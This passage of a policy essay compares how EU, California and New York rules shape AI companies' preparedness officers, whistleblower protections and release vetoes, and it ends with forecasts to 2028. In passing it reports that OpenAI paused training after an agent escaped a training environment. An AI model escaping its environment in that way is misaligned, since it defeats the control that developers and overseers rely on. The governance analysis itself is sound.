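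The same clause gives companies a reason not to put a veto in writing, since a company can hardly break a commitment about who decides if it never made a specific one. OpenAI's decision rules are in its Preparedness Framework, not in the document it wrote to comply with the law, and OpenAI says the framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The state's ability to enforce those rules may depend on whether a court treats the two documents as one.

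California does more for preparedness staff by protecting whistleblowers. The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which is close to a legal definition of a preparedness specialist. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law, the company may not punish the employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.

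Suppose a head of preparedness gives the chief executive such a warning about a launch, and the company moves her to another job a month later. If she sues, she must show that her warning probably contributed to the move. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have moved her anyway. Blaming a restructuring, as the German data protection officer's employer did, would not be enough without strong evidence. The protection is limited because a court would have to accept that the move was retaliation, and a complaint that the tests need another two weeks may not describe a specific danger.

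Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. This gives preparedness staff a legal route to the board, though launches can be less than three months apart.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

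### New York: three contacts for inquiries

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

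The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same large companies if their models are developed, deployed or operating in the state. It repeats California's phrase about "instituting internal governance practices" but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law has no equivalent of California's section on whistleblowers.

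New York is the only one of the three to require named people. Before a large company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement giving the "name and contact information of a point of contact", and the same for a second and third contact. But the contacts' only duty under the law is to receive government inquiries, so a company lawyer could fill the role. The state won't publish the names.

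The regulator may matter more than the contacts. The law creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to designate a chief information security officer. The office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could probably ask companies who is responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. Ordering them to create a post would go beyond reporting, and companies would have good grounds to challenge it. A separate bill, still in committee in the New York State Senate, would have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks.

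| Question | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require a named officer? | No, though it suggests an executive | No | Only contacts for inquiries |
| Does it require an assigned function? | Yes, four of them | No | No |
| Does it require a description of internal governance? | Yes, in a framework the AI Office can see | Yes, in public | Yes, in public and "in detail" |
| Who is bound? | Signatories; the AI Act binds the others | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers active in the state |
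| What is the largest penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation |
| Is it in force? | Duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that either American law covers. Delaying a major model by a few weeks could easily cost more.

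### Drafts that named senior staff

Earlier American bills went further. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the version of the RAISE Act New York's Senate passed almost unanimously in June 2025 required safety protocols before release and annual reviews. Those protocols had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The amended law replaced the article containing these requirements with the language about internal governance practices.

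SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would similarly have required developers to designate senior staff to make sure employees followed the safety protocol. An early draft also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators later removed the perjury clause.

Neither bill would have given the designated officer a veto. But both would have made the officer answerable for compliance, which is a strong reason to demand evidence before agreeing to a launch. The perjury clause would have had the most effect, because it put the legal risk on an individual who could also act to reduce it.

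The laws that survived penalise the company, not its executives. The two main federal drafts of 2026 also seem aimed at developers. In June, a bipartisan House group published a draft that would require public safety frameworks and penalise violations by up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A month-long violation could cost about $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

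If the government had a veto, the chief executive could treat its approval as the only one that matters and see no need for an internal veto. The company would still need someone to prepare the evidence for the regulator, and that person's doubts would carry more weight because the regulator might share them.

### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can direct agencies to sue, but it can't repeal a state law.

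A House draft bill would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The bill's sponsors say that transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection belong at the federal level. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. A Senate draft would also override state laws.

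Neither draft seems to have become law. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the November elections. As of early December 2026, California's law therefore still applies, and New York's is due to take effect within a month. If Congress overrode the state laws on the House draft's terms, preparedness roles would probably change little, since the federal law would also rely on published frameworks.

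### What pushes companies towards a common role

The stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI are planning could plausibly create pressure for a common role. American rules require listed companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk and to identify the management positions responsible for cybersecurity threats to the company. No comparable rule covers the danger a company's models pose to everyone else, but investors who are told who handles cybersecurity may well ask who handles that danger.

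A stock market listing also makes it riskier for a company to exaggerate its safety officer's authority. If the company tells investors that the officer can stop any launch, and the chief executive then goes ahead with one the officer refused to approve, shareholders may sue. Careful lawyers would probably describe the post more modestly. Listings could therefore make safety officers more common but weaken their written powers.

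Insurers and large customers could also push companies toward a common role, though the evidence for this is thin. An insurer wants to know who controls a risk before pricing it, and a bank buying an AI system will want somebody to answer its questions. Both are likely to care more about leaked data, faulty output and interrupted service than about biological weapons. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums. Government agencies are more powerful customers, but their contracts could weaken the legal pressure, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

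Staff who change companies spread ideas more directly. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI's preparedness post, and Paul Christiano, once a trustee at Anthropic, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. They know how another company runs its reviews and can ask why their new company's reviews are weaker, if they are. But they can't bring their old employer's rules with them, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro without adopting Anthropic's requirement for a second signature.

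Preparedness roles may spread fastest through shared documents. In August 2025, METR (2025) released an editable template for a safety framework into the public domain. The November version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53, and it has a section on who is responsible for risk and what resources they get. A small company with no governance specialists could use it to adopt the EU Code's division of responsibilities in an afternoon, but would need much longer to find an executive willing to refuse a launch.

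The EU Code may also influence companies outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter could shape what governments elsewhere expect. The Code could also have influence through the two American laws, which both require companies to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry consensus best practices". If most large companies appointed an independent risk executive because of the Code, a company without one would have to explain why, at least in its published framework.

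Legal duties can also widen the scope of preparedness work. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but the compliance document it wrote for California and the EU covers "harmful manipulation", so someone at the company now has to assess it.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting that September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

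OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. If companies shared this measure, it would be harder for one to deny that its model had reached a threshold. But a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous, and perplexity doesn't measure whether safeguards work, so each company would still need people to judge both.

The proposal doesn't say who those people should be. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), it also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is partly a judgement about each company's own monitoring. If the company that wants to go past the limit also decides whether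 its monitoring is good enough, the arrangement will resemble today's release decisions.

Even so, common limits would make a safety officer's job easier. An officer who asks for a delay is usually told that a competitor will launch anyway. That objection is much weaker if the competitor faces the same test.

### What pushes companies away from it

Competition is the strongest pressure against a veto. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. It argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. A company that gives its safety officer a protected veto takes on that risk alone, permanently and in advance. An ordinary pause is less of a commitment because the chief executive can end it. An officer with a protected veto could also refuse to use the clause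 that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's release.

Some people may also refuse the job if it exposes them to personal liability. Current laws don't impose that liability, but a named officer is an obvious person to blame after a disaster, in court or in the press. Liability without authority would be the worst combination, because sensible candidates would decline the job and whoever accepted it might spend more time protecting themselves than examining models. An officer who had the power to block a release could fairly be held responsible for approving it. Legislators who want personal accountability would therefore do better to place it on whoever decides whether to release a model, which at OpenAI is the chief executive.

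There may also be too few qualified people. The officer has to understand biology, hacking and machine learning well enough to question specialists, and be senior enough to disagree with the chief executive. OpenAI's post stood empty for most of a year. The EU's condition that the monitoring executive must not run research makes the search harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models best are running research. Companies can reduce the problem by giving the officer a strong technical staff. Under the Code, small companies may also give board oversight to a single director.

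The last objection is that safety should be everyone's job. The behaviour of trading desks after banks appointed chief risk officers is a good reason not to make a safety officer solely responsible, but it isn't a reason to have no safety officer. If responsibility for a risk is shared by everyone, no specific person has to refuse a launch. The EU Code deals with this sensibly by making research and product executives responsible for the risks they create and having a separate executive check on them.

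### Forecasts to the end of 2028

These forecasts cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The percentages are judgements based on the evidence above, not the output of a model.

There is about a 30% chance that at least four of the six companies will have a filled post whose title marks it as devoted to severe AI risks, such as Head of Preparedness or Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic and Meta have one now. OpenAI's seems to be vacant, and Microsoft's responsible AI officer has a much wider remit. No law requires such a title, and companies rename posts whenever they reorganise. The EU's suggestion may also lead them to appoint an ordinary chief risk officer, who would do some of the same work but would not count towards this forecast. The chance that four of the six settle on the same title is below 5%.

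There is about an 80% chance that at least five of the six companies will state publicly which post or body assesses severe risks and which one decides on releases. Most of them already do this in some form, and the law in all three places pushes them to continue. The main reason for doubt is that a vague framework is harder to violate. xAI's framework became vaguer in June, and the EU Code lets companies tell the AI Office things they don't tell the public. Nearly all of these companies could therefore assign these duties internally while outsiders still can't see who performs them.

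There is about a 10% chance that at least two of the six companies will publish a rule creating a protected veto, which would let a safety officer with no research or product duties refuse a release and prevent the chief executive from overruling or dismissing the officer alone. None has such a rule today. Anthropic could appoint someone outside research as its officer and require the board's consent to a dismissal. OpenAI could extend the veto in its September training guidelines to releases, but it would also need to give its head of safety a different boss. Both companies' changes would be easy to draft, but a chief executive would have to propose or at least tolerate them, and a company would not yet gain any legal or commercial advantage by making them.

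| Forecast | Events that would raise it | Events that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI appoints a new Head of Preparedness; New York's regulator asks companies to name a responsible executive; a stock exchange or securities regulator does the same | OpenAI goes through 2027 without filling the post; Anthropic merges its officer's duties into another job |
| Assigned function | The AI Office questions a company about its four functions; New York passes minimum standards for frameworks; xAI names its risk owners | Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them; companies move their governance rules into unpublished documents |
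| Protected veto | A company requires board approval to remove its safety officer; a published record shows a refusal that held; companies agree on common limits with an outside enforcer | A company overrules its safety officer and suffers no penalty; a rival gains a large lead during a voluntary pause; a government licence replaces internal approval |

A serious accident would make all three more likely, but probably the veto least. The law that made large American banks appoint risk officers after the financial crisis did not give those officers a veto.
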